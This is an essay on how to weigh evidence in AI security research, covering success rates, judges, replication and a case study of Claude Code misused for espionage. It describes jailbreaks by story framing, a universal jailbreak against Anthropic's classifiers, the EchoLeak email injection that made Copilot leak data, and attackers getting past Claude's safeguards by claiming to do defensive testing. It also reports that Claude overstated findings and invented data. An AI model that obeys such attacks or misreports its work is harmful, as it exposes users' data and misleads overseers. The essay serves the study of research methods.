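# Independent replication and complete reporting as grounds for trusting AI security research

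## The claims AI security research makes and what strong evidence for them means

AI security research studies attacks on AI systems, defences against those attacks, and what AI systems can do when someone uses them to carry out attacks. Most current work concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the software that companies build around them. The field draws on computer security, where researchers test systems by trying to break them, and on machine learning, where researchers compare methods by their scores on a shared set of test items. A single paper often uses both approaches, which require different evidence.

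The best-known kind of attack is the jailbreak. For example, a chatbot refuses to give instructions that its developer trained it to withhold, but provides them when the user presents the same request as a scene in a story. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the field's standard taxonomy, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. "Direct" means that the attacker is the system's main user and types to it.

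A prompt injection exploits the way an application combines its own trusted instructions with other people's text in one input to the model. The attacker need not be a user of the application. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that reads its user's mail and files. A stranger could make the assistant leak data by sending one crafted email, without the victim clicking anything. The security group Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and the software developer Willison (2025) noted that Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June.

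To defend its model Claude against jailbreaks, Anthropic added classifiers, extra models that screen conversations for dangerous knowledge about weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

In the last example, the AI system is the attacker. The taxonomy defines an agent as a program that takes in information from its environment and acts on its own initiative towards a goal someone else has set. In a simple test of an agent's hacking ability, a researcher sets up an isolated copy of a web application with a known flaw, puts a secret file behind the login, and gives the agent the application's address. If the agent returns the contents of the file, it has very probably exploited the flaw.

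Papers on all of this make claims of four kinds:

1. An existence claim: the attack works at all, at least once, against a particular system.
2. A rate claim: the attack works in a given share of attempts.
3. A defence claim: with the protection in place, attacks of a certain class fail.
4. A capability claim: an AI system can carry out a certain piece of offensive work.

Writers can easily shift from one kind of claim to another within an abstract, and evidence that settles one can do little to settle the others.

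### What a single case can settle

One verified success proves an existence claim, the claim that at least one success is possible. Showing that one email could make Copilot leak data doesn't require a sample, a control group or a significance test. But somebody has to verify that the forbidden thing happened and that the attack caused it. A chatbot may produce a confident but nonsensical recipe, and an agent may find the secret file in a place where the researcher left it by accident.

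An existence claim should also specify a snapshot, meaning one fixed, dated version of a model, because companies update their models, often without changing the name. A jailbreak that worked on a spring snapshot may fail in autumn because the developer retrained the model in between. The original claim would still be true, just as the account of EchoLeak is still true after Microsoft's fix.

The meaning of an attack result also depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can access and can spend. For access, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four capabilities: sending queries to the model, controlling documents or web pages that it will read, controlling part of its training data, and changing the model itself. Knowledge runs from white-box, where the attacker knows everything including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that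 determine its behaviour), to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing. An ordinary jailbreak requires only queries, while EchoLeak required control of one email. An attack that works only for someone who can rewrite the model's weights may be real but of little concern to a company that keeps its weights private.

Defence claims have the opposite logic, because they cover every attack that the threat model allows, including those that nobody has tried. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, sets this out in terms of sets. Let Y be the set of passwords that will keep an account safe. A break-in shows that a password lies outside Y. Nothing that anyone can observe shows that a password lies inside it, since the break-in may simply not have happened yet. Herley mentions having used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without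 incident, and those fifteen years do not establish that the password is secure. Now take the claim that some measure is sufficient for security, which is to say that everything with the measure lies inside Y. One item that has the measure and gets broken anyway refutes it. (Claims that a measure is *necessary* fare worse. To refute one, somebody would have to exhibit a system that lacks the measure and is secure, and no one can observe that a system is secure. Herley's complaint is that security advice therefore piles up and never shrinks.)

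One verified counterexample defeats a defence claim, provided that it falls within the threat model. Suppose a developer says a safeguard holds against people who can only send queries, and someone defeats it by retraining the model on their own computer. The claim survives, but the attack undermines the assumption that the threat model describes the attackers who matter. For a company about to publish its model's weights, that matters more than the claim's survival. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos held that scientific theories and mathematical theorems do, respectively. On that view, a break is a normal reason to state a claim more exactly.

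Whether a result refutes a claim about Anthropic's classifiers depends on exactly what the claim states. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a protected Claude for a week, over eight levels, each with a question on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which hosts such bounty programmes, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many questions. That result refutes the claim that the system admits no universal jailbreak, but the 4.4% figure can still be correct, because it is a rate over a certain collection of attacks. The result also depends on what counts as a counterexample. For an earlier trial of a prototype, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* required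 detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, so a strategy that extracted nine would not have counted as breaking the defence.

Many published defence claims have failed under later testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used adaptive attacks, which are designed with the specific defence in mind, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. They also checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not just fooled the scoring. A much lower success rate would be enough to refute the claim that a defence holds, but a rate of 90% also counts against the weaker claim that the defence is worth having because it stops most attempts.

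Capability claims can resemble either attack claims or defence claims. One verified takeover of a test server proves that the agent can do it under those conditions. A failed attempt proves much less, because better tools, a longer time limit or a differently worded instruction might have produced a success. The claim that a model cannot do something is therefore like a defence claim, because one counterexample disproves it.

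### Rates, and who does the counting

No single case settles a rate claim. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test items, that count as successes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences that filter a model's input, uses the plain version:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of jailbroken conversations}}{\text{total number of conversations}}$$

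A judge decides which conversations count as successes. It can be a person, a rule or a language model, and it labels each response a success or failure in light of the original request. *Breaking the Assumptions* used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, as its judge. Three people independently checked a subset of the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. This is better than no check, but the success rate still includes any errors the classifier made in the conversations that nobody reread.

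*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful account of what an attack success rate means. It distinguishes the true criterion of success, which a study can rarely apply directly, from the judge used to approximate it. A precise judge is not necessarily a good one. The paper's example is a rule that counts every response containing the word "hibiscus" as a success, which is exact but has nothing to do with safety. The paper also treats the measured rate as an estimate of the probability of success for a given criterion, distribution of harmful requests and set of attack conditions. If any of the three changes, the rate estimates a different quantity, even if it appears under the same heading in a table.

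Chouldechova and colleagues use the running example of a new jailbreak that succeeds 65% of the time against one system, where an older one succeeds 40% of the time. The comparison is indisputable as a description of those particular attempts. Claiming that the new method would also do better on other requests is an inference, which is subject to sampling error. If the 65% came from 100 independent requests, the conventional 95% interval runs from about 55% to 74%. Calling the new method superior is an evaluation that builds on the inference and also requires the two rates to measure the same thing. When they don't, Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a clinical trial that sets three-year survival under the old treatment against two-year survival under the new one. A larger sample would not make that comparison valid, and they find that comparisons of this type are common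 in published work on jailbreaks.

A success rate is hard to interpret without the procedure used to measure it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom, and that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attacks.

A small number of trials can make an attack look more reliable than it is. *Breaking the Assumptions* notes that if all N independent trials have the same outcome, the lower end of the 95% interval for the underlying rate is $0.025^{1/N}$. This is 0.48 for five successes in five attempts and 0.54 for six in six. Five successes in five attempts therefore show that an attack can work, but they don't show, at the usual standard, that it works more than half the time.

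A reader needs a study's artefacts to check how it arrived at the rate it reports. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, defines an artefact as a digital object that the authors made for the study or that the study generated. In AI security, artefacts include code, data, prompts, model weights and logs.

### How far a report should move a reader

The strength of a piece of evidence is how far it should move a reasonable reader, which depends on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and how probable if it were false. The quotient of the two is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs the updating of beliefs, takes a simple form when one writes beliefs as odds. For a claim H and evidence E:

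$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

The odds that a claim is true after seeing evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Suppose a true claim passes a test 80% of the time and a false one passes it 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a reader who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, ends at 4 to 1, or 80%. If the claim fails the test, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the same reader drops to 20%.

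The prior probability of a claim matters as much as the test. If a reader gave the claim only a 10% chance beforehand, odds of 1 to 9, evidence that multiplies the odds by four raises them to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this point about medicine. The probability that a statistically significant finding is true depends on its prior probability, the study's power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and the significance level. With 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, the likelihood ratio is 16, but if only one candidate in a hundred is real, a significant result raises its probability to only about 14%. Something similar happened in genetics. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links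 that had been studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently. They attribute this to false positives, publication bias and weak studies, among other causes.

The same formula explains why a single case can count for so much in security. If a defence really holds, a verified break within its threat model has probability zero, so one such break would reduce any prior confidence in the defence to zero. In practice verification can go wrong, so the probability is small rather than zero. Passing tests is much weaker evidence. Suppose a sound defence always passes, but the tests are so mild that nine in ten unsound defences pass too. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.9, and a reader who was 50% confident that the defence was sound should move to about 53%. The results of Nasr and colleagues on 12 defences suggest that the tests in the original papers were often close to this mild.

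Replication tests a claim again on new data, whereas reproduction reruns the original code and data. Each replication a claim passes multiplies the odds that it is true by a further ratio, provided the tests do not share a flaw that would let a false claim pass them all. Complete reporting affects the ratio for a single result. A reader who can see the judge, the snapshot and the number of attempts can work out whether a false claim would have passed 20% of the time or 60%. A reader who cannot see them has to allow for 60%, which lowers the ratio from 4 to about 1.3, so a pass raises belief from 50% to only 57%.

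## Reproduction, replication and generalisation

Researchers disagree about what to call a repeated study, and some fields use "reproduction" and "replication" in opposite senses. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. A result is generalisable if it also appears in contexts or populations that differ from the original ones. Under these definitions, replication differs from reproduction because it uses new data. Anyone can collect those data, so investigators can replicate their own results.

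The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many computing journals and conference proceedings, puts badges on papers whose results somebody has confirmed. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a paper counts as reproduced when a different team obtains its result with the authors' own artefacts, and as replicated when a different team does so with artefacts it developed completely independently. Badges from before mid-May 2020 use the two words the other way round, because ACM swapped them to agree with other sciences but left the old badges unchanged.

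The National Academies define replication by whether the data are new, while ACM defines it by who did the work and whose artefacts they used. Suppose a second team runs the authors' jailbreak detector on freshly collected prompts. The National Academies would call this a replication, but ACM would not, because the detector came from the authors. The two would also disagree if the authors repeated their own study on new prompts, because ACM requires a different team. Some repeats fit neither definition. Suppose a second team builds its own detector from the description in the paper and tests it on the authors' original prompts. The prompts are not new data, and they are also artefacts that the authors supplied. The National Academies would not call this a reproduction either, because the code is new.

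Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, uses the term "independent reproducibility" for reimplementation, which means getting a paper's results without its authors' code. Reimplementation tests whether the written description is complete and whether the result depends on an unreported detail of the original code. A failed reimplementation is harder to interpret, since the claim may be false, the description may lack a step, or the second researcher may have made a mistake. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) therefore treats the original code as a necessary companion to the article. A researcher whose own version fails can compare the two programs and find where they differ.

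### How often reimplementation worked

Raff measured how often machine learning papers could be reimplemented, in the years before large language models dominated the field. Between 2012 and 2017 he began implementing 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, that each proposed at least one new method. He excluded papers whose code he had seen before succeeding with his own, and papers by close friends, colleagues or advisers. He counted an attempt as successful if he could confirm at least 75% of the paper's claims with his own code, with some leeway on speed and exact figures. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

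Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with successful reproduction. The strongest was readability, which he scored by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a complete implementation. He reproduced every paper that took a single reading. This measure is partly circular, because a paper that never yields a working program is likely to get more readings. Among the less subjective predictors, success was more likely if a paper stated its hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, or had more tables, and less likely if it had more equations per page. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one.

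Raff's success in reproducing a paper was not significantly related to whether its authors had released their code or to its year of publication. He emailed authors about 50 papers, often to ask for missing details. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Raff acknowledges that a reply may also have encouraged him to keep trying, but the gap suggests that many of these papers left out information only their authors had.

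Raff rarely suspected that a result he failed to reproduce was wrong, and he attributed most of the 93 failures to ambiguous notation, missing steps and unstated settings. One success took him four and a half years, so some of the failures may be attempts he had not yet finished. The 63.5% success rate is also one person's record, and many of his attempts were for a software library he was writing, for which he often chose well-known methods that lecture notes already explained. It is therefore not a reliable estimate for papers on jailbreaks. Missing details probably do make those papers harder to reproduce, since an attack's success rate can depend on the wording of a prompt, the number of attempts or the instructions to the judge, just as a trained model's accuracy depends on its hyperparameters.

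### The Tree of Validity

"Replication" covers so many changes that readers can tell little from the word alone about what a second team did. ACM's badges don't help much, as Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues note in *SoK*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, because ACM awards "Results Reproduced" even if the second team used the original team's artefacts only in part. They propose a diagram, the Tree of Validity, to record which parts of an experiment a second team kept and which it changed.

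The root of the tree is the problem, or scientific question. It stays fixed because a different question would make a different study. The tree has four layers below the problem. The domain is the environment of the experiment, including the population studied, the date, the software and the hardware. The method is the way of gathering or handling data. The data are the measurements or observations, and the analysis turns them into a quantity. In a jailbreak study, the domain would be a snapshot of a model and a set of harmful requests, the method would be the attack script, the data would be the transcripts, and the analysis would be the judge and the calculation of the success rate.

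At each of the four layers, the second team either keeps the original choice or changes it, so the tree has $2^4 = 16$ paths from root to tip. Keeping everything is reproduction. Changing only the method, by rewriting the code from the paper's description, is reimplementation. The remaining paths are mostly kinds of replication, which the older vocabulary groups together. Some paths can be impossible. If the data are transcripts, a new model or script produces new ones, so the data can stay the same only if the domain and the method do, which leaves 10 of the 16 paths.

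The paths open to a second team also depend on what the first team released. Olszewski and colleagues give the example of Jia and colleagues (2021), who trained models to give unusual answers to certain inputs so that an owner could recognise a stolen copy. Jia and colleagues released the code for training such models, but not the code for an experiment in which the thief trains the copy further to remove the unusual answers. A second team can therefore reproduce the training but has to write the code for the thief's part itself.

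Researchers can split a layer or add new ones, and in security the most useful addition is the threat model. A reproduction must use the original threat model. A replication may change it but must state the change, or readers may mistake a failure caused by a weaker attacker for evidence that the original claim is false. An adaptive attack is a separate case because it changes both the threat model and the method.

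Olszewski and colleagues also applied the tree to two papers that had won USENIX's Distinguished Artifact award. In one, Bollinger and colleagues (2022) trained a program to detect websites whose cookies break European privacy law. When Olszewski and colleagues ran the paper's web crawler in January 2025, 1,032 of the 6,940 addresses (14.9%) no longer worked, and the crawl found only 42% as many advertising cookies as the original crawl. They could still train the program on the stored data, but nobody could collect those data again, as Bollinger and colleagues had said in their documentation.

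The other paper introduced XCheck, a system that uses CT scans to check 3D-printed medical devices for tampering. The paper has a "Results Reproduced" badge, but the committee that awarded it only analysed the authors' stored scans. It didn't print or scan any devices, though an object's position in the scanner can affect the result. In both cases a second team could start only partway down the tree, at the data. Two hand-picked papers don't give a rate, but since these won prizes for their artefacts, ordinary papers are unlikely to do better. In AI security, the equivalent would be a committee that reran the scoring of stored transcripts, which would check the analysis but not whether the attack works.

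### Three hard cases

The usual terms don't fit some studies of AI models well. For example, many researchers use a model through an API, an interface that sends their queries to a company's servers, where the model may change between runs. The tree shows what each kind of repeat keeps the same from the original study.

| Repeat | Domain | Method | Data | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same script, after the model behind the API has changed | Changed, perhaps without the researcher's knowledge | Kept | Changed | Kept, unless the judge is also behind an API |
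| Same attack on a newer model | Changed on purpose | Kept | Changed | Kept |
| Same transcripts, scored by another judge | Kept | Kept | Kept | Changed |

A researcher who reruns a script against an API may believe she is reproducing a result when she is testing it on a different model. The National Academies describe the same problem in economics, where large databases keep growing, so the same query returns a different dataset at a later date and a result can be replicated but not reproduced.

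If the attack still works after the model has changed, that is good evidence that the original claim was true and shows that the attack survived at least one update. A failure is much weaker evidence against the claim, because the company may have fixed the flaw. Suppose a real attack has a 50% chance of surviving an unannounced update, while a spurious one would appear to work 5% of the time. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.05 = 10, which raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 91%. A failure has a ratio of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, which lowers that confidence from 50% to 34%. Against the original snapshot, where a real attack might work again 95% of the time, a failure would lower it from 50% to 5%. A researcher who can't find out whether the snapshot has changed should therefore treat a failure as weak evidence. If the original team saved its transcripts, she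 can at least check the scoring.

When the researcher runs the attack on a newer model, she follows the same path through the tree, but this time she knows what she has changed and is testing generalisation. If the attack succeeds, the weakness is not peculiar to one snapshot, though a similar success rate would be partly a coincidence because the original claim does not predict the rate on another model. A failure limits the claim without refuting it, and does not show whether the newer model is more robust or the attack needs adjusting. As Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge, two repeats can follow the same path and still differ, because the tree records that the domain changed but not what replaced it. A report of either repeat should therefore name both snapshots.

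Scoring the same transcripts with a second judge is neither a replication in the National Academies' sense, because it produces no new data, nor a reproduction, because it changes the conditions of analysis. If the two judges agree, the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one of them, although two language models may make the same errors. Agreement doesn't reduce sampling error, because the transcripts are the same. If the judges disagree, the reported rate depends on the choice of judge, and somebody has to read a sample of the transcripts to find out which judge is closer to the true criterion. Disagreement matters less when both judges rank the attacks in the same order, because many papers mainly claim that their attack beats an older one.

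### A domain that changes with time

Like AI models, other subjects of security research can change between a study and its repeat. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions with snippets of code, which other users later edit. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six studies of the security of those snippets on a more recent copy of the site. Two studies of misused cryptography in Java gave stable results, but the results of the other four differed too much to support the original conclusions.

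One of the four studies examined C and C++ snippets with security weaknesses and found that 41.8% of those users had revised three or more times had improved. In the repeat, the figure was 7.4%. But Jallow and Bugiel also used a newer version of the weakness scanner, so the method changed along with the domain, and the drop is not due to time alone. Another study introduced a tool for finding insecure snippets and reported a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of the snippets it flagged really were insecure. On the newer data, its precision was 11%. However, even on the original data, the tool flagged 26,550 posts as insecure in the repeat, compared with 12,458 in the original study.

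Jallow and Bugiel conclude that the older results lack context but are not invalid, and they advise researchers to treat the site as a series of measurements over time. The same advice applies to hosted AI models, where a success rate is hard to repeat or interpret without a date and a model snapshot.

### Whether rerunning the code proves anything

Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, argues that exact reruns, which he calls "replicability", are hardly worth having. He reserves "reproducibility" for repeats that change something, and thinks that the more a second experiment differs from the first, the more its agreement counts. His example is the speed of light. In 1671 Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and he inferred that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers instead attributed the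 delay to something about Jupiter. Most accepted Rømer's explanation only after 1729, when Bradley found that the apparent positions of stars shift in a way that a finite speed of light would explain and nothing about Jupiter could. An exact repeat of Rømer's observations would not have ruled out the rival explanation.

The same reasoning applies to code. The National Academies concede that if a program contains a mistake, another researcher who runs it will get consistent but wrong results. A judge that counts some refusals as successes will inflate an attack's success rate on every rerun. Drummond thinks reruns serve at best to catch fraud, which he considers too rare in machine learning to justify the effort.

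A successful rerun is weak evidence for a claim, but a failed one can be strong evidence against it. A rerun catches honest misreporting, such as a figure copied from the wrong file or a result that the released code never produced. Suppose one in five false claims comes from such misreporting and the other four come from faulty code, which gives the same wrong result when rerun. Suppose also that a true claim passes a rerun 95% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, and raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 54%. A failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 and lowers that confidence from 50% to 20%. The 20% figure assumes that the artefact is intact. Reruns often fail because files are missing or software has changed, and such failures are little evidence against the claim.

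Sharing code also makes faults easier to find. The National Academies cite an economist's attempt to reproduce earlier results, which exposed errors in a statistics program that many researchers in the field were using. If researchers publish only a success rate, nobody can find out that their judge miscounted refusals. With the judge's code and the transcripts, a reader could discover it in an afternoon. But faults in shared code can still go unnoticed if nobody looks for them. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* mentions unnoticed bugs in popular open-source code, including one that affected the rate of false positives in brain-imaging studies.

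*A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) argues that open code may make reruns easier while creating new problems for independent repeats. One possible problem is that a team that builds on the original program inherits its faults and may mistake the agreement for confirmation. Raff similarly refused to look at authors' code, so that it wouldn't bias him where it differed from the paper. But his data show only that releasing code made no detectable difference to someone who wasn't using it, not that it did harm. The danger comes from treating a rerun as an independent test, and it disappears if the second team writes its own version first and opens the original only when the results disagree.

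Reproduction is also useful as the first step of a replication. One of the Stack Overflow studies had looked for insecure Python code. Jallow and Bugiel first ran that study's program on data from 2018, the year the study had used, and got the published numbers. They then moved to the newer data, where the share of questions with at least one insecure answer was 4.9%, down from 18.1%. Because they had first reproduced the original numbers, the drop very probably comes from the newer data and not from a mistake in the replication.

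## What makes a replication independent

ACM requires a different team for either of its badges. But a different team that runs the authors' artefacts also takes over their judge and their test prompts, and it may get its money from the same company. One mistake in anything the two teams share can produce both results. It therefore helps to split independence into six questions:

1. Are the people different? Newcomers have only what the authors wrote down, so they notice a missing step that the authors would fill in from memory.
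2. Do they have different money and interests? People who gain from a claim tend to stop looking for errors once the result comes out right.
3. Did they write their own code? If not, they inherit its bugs.
4. Did they use a different judge? If not, they share its scoring errors.
5. Did they use different test items? The authors may have tuned an attack on the same prompts they report.
6. Could they publish a negative result? If not, a reader will see their results only when they agree with the original.

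The table rates five kinds of repeater on each question. The ratings are for typical cases, and a particular study may do better or worse.

| Repeater | People | Money and interests | Code | Judge | Test items | Free to publish a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | Same | Same | Same | Same | New, if they collect some | Yes, but with little to gain |
| Artefact committee following the authors' instructions | Different | Mostly different | Same | Same | Same | Rarely |
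| Outside team running the authors' code | Different | Usually different | Same | Same, unless they replace it | New, if they collect some | Yes |
| Outside team working from the text | Different | Usually different | New | Often the same | Often the same | Yes |
| Government institute with access from the developer | Different | Mostly different | Usually new | Usually new | Usually new | Depends on the terms |

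Authors who repeat their own study on fresh prompts do badly in the table, but they can still find out whether the first result was luck. An artefact committee, which checks for a conference that a paper's artefacts work, brings in different people but shares nearly everything else with the original study. If the check fails, the paper usually goes without a badge, so readers can't tell it from a paper whose authors never applied. Among the academics who repeat a study, the team working from the paper's text has the strongest claim to independence, but it may well use the original authors' judge, because many papers use the same public classifiers.

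A government institute can bring its own tools and test items, but the developer controls access to the model. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham of Anthropic says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests Claude models before release under voluntary agreements. A developer can withdraw voluntary access, so an institute that expects to need it again has some reason to soften a bad result.

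A replicator can have different interests from the original researchers without being neutral. A company that sells a rival defence, for example, has an interest in a competitor's defence failing. If it tries hard to break that defence and reports that it couldn't, this is stronger evidence for the defence than the same report from a friend of the competitor. If it reports a break, readers should check the threat model before believing it.

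### How a shared flaw cancels a second pass

In the first section's example, true claims passed a test 80% of the time and false ones 20%, so one pass, with a ratio of 4, raised a reader's belief from 50% to 80%. For a second test, Bayes' rule needs the chance of another pass *given that the claim has already passed once*:

$$\text{odds after both} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E_2\mid H, E_1)}{P(E_2\mid \text{not }H, E_1)}$$

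Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two passes. If the tests are independent, then once we know whether the claim is true, the first pass doesn't change the probability of the second. The last ratio is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 again, so the two ratios multiply to 16 and the reader's belief rises to 94%.

Suppose every false claim that passed did so because the judge counted refusals as successes. If the second test uses the same judge, a false claim that passed once is as likely to pass again as a true one, say 80% for both. The last ratio is then 0.8/0.8 = 1, so belief stays at 80%, and ten more passes with that judge wouldn't change it.

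Most real cases lie between these two. If the judge's errors caused half of the false passes and luck caused the other half, a false claim passes again with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and belief in the claim rises to 86%. So a second team on a small budget should first replace whatever is most likely to be wrong. The judge is the most likely source of error when a jailbreak has a high success rate and no human has checked the labels.

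Limits on publication weaken the evidence from a pass in a different way. Suppose a developer lets three outside teams test a claim and publishes one favourable report if it gets any. A true claim passes at least one of three independent tests 99% of the time, and a false one 49% of the time ($1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$). The published pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, and a reader who gave the claim an 80% chance of being true should raise that to 89%, even though each team worked independently and reported honestly. A reader who knows that the developer commissioned three tests, and sees no report, should conclude that all three failed.

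### Failure through lack of skill

Researchers whose result doesn't replicate often reply that the second team did the work badly. This can be true, because an attack may need tuning that takes its inventors months to learn. If an outsider gives up after a week, the failure is only weak evidence that the attack doesn't work.

The objection weakens failures but leaves passes alone. Suppose the outside team has a 50% chance of botching the repeat and that a botched repeat of an attack always fails. A true claim then passes 40% of the time and a false one 10%, so a pass still has a ratio of 4. A failure has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. For a reader at 80%, a failure by this team lowers belief only to 73%, while a failure by a team that never botches would lower it to 50%. (For a defence claim the effect is reversed. An attacker without skill breaks nothing, so an unsound defence survives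 the test, and it is the pass that loses value.)

Before testing the disputed attack, a team can check its own skill by running an older attack that is known to work on the same model and seeing whether it gets the usual success rate. If it does, incompetence becomes a poor explanation for its result on the disputed attack. Jallow and Bugiel's first run on the old Stack Overflow data served a similar purpose.

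A replicator can also ask the authors for help, and Raff succeeded far more often with papers whose authors answered him. But authors may go beyond supplying a missing setting and suggest a different model, then more attempts, then prompts that "work better", until the result appears. Each suggestion gives a false claim another chance to pass, just as running three tests and publishing only one does.

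Contact with the original authors can reduce a replication's independence, by an amount that depends on what they supply. A learning rate or a missing line of a prompt reduces it only a little, but the judge and the test items reduce it a lot, because errors in those can produce a false pass. A careful team would therefore run its own version first and record the result, then send the authors its questions in writing, keep its own judge and test items, and report the results from before and after the contact.

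### Events that nobody can repeat

Some important claims in AI security are about one-time events, such as a spying campaign, that nobody can rerun. Other people can only corroborate such a claim, by finding evidence of the same event that does not come from the first source. If a model's developer says that a customer used the model to break into a company, the company's own server logs would corroborate it. The six questions still apply, with the records taking the place of the test items.

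Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group had told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own, with people approving the main steps.

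Outsiders could check whether the story was plausible. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) pointed out that people have used role-play to get around chatbot safeguards since the first days of ChatGPT, and that many tasks in an intrusion resemble Claude Code's everyday programming. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that researchers at New York University had already built a similar system that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. These points raise the prior probability of the reported attack, but they are not evidence that it happened.

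They had much less evidence about the event itself. Investigators of an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. Other organisations can search their own records for these and find out whether they were victims too. As Murray noted, Anthropic published none. It also named no victims, and Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, complained on LinkedIn that nobody outside knew how often the model had made things up or how often people had to step in. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with firms and laboratories with which it has agreements. Those recipients may have confirmed parts of the account, but that can't persuade the public if it stays private.

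The 80 to 90% figure is the weakest part of the account. Anthropic derived it from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish a count of tasks or a rule for deciding who had done each one. The figure is also a percentage of different things in different places. It refers to tactical operations in the full report, the whole campaign in Anthropic's summary post, and the work that previously required humans in Graham's testimony. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that people did this. Counting that labour would lower the percentage, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated without the attackers' own records of their time.

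Anthropic also used the speed of the attack as proof that the AI was working autonomously. Its summary post first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", so the first figure was hundreds of times too high. Only someone with the usage logs could have been sure of the error, and Anthropic held them. Even the corrected speed shows only that a machine was sending the requests, not how many of the decisions were Claude's.

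In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asks why attackers should get reliable work from models that keep frustrating everyone else. His argument rests on how unlikely the claim seems beforehand, and it casts more doubt on the 90% figure than on whether the attack happened. Anthropic conceded part of it by reporting that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. They may have caught its mistakes, but the company did not explain how they checked.

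Many later documents repeat Anthropic's account without adding to the evidence for it. The letter in which the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic to testify takes its facts from the company's report. Another witness at the hearing, the investor Michael Coates, cited the same report to show what attackers can now do. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, lists more than two dozen techniques for the campaign and cites that report for each. Any mistake in Anthropic's report would appear in all three, so each has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

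That leaves readers with only Anthropic's word. Its word is fairly good evidence that hackers used Claude in real intrusions, because a company has little reason to invent a misuse of its own product. It is weaker evidence for the estimate of Claude's autonomy. Anthropic sells the model and presented the case as a reason to use it for defence, so a high figure did not plainly go against its interests.

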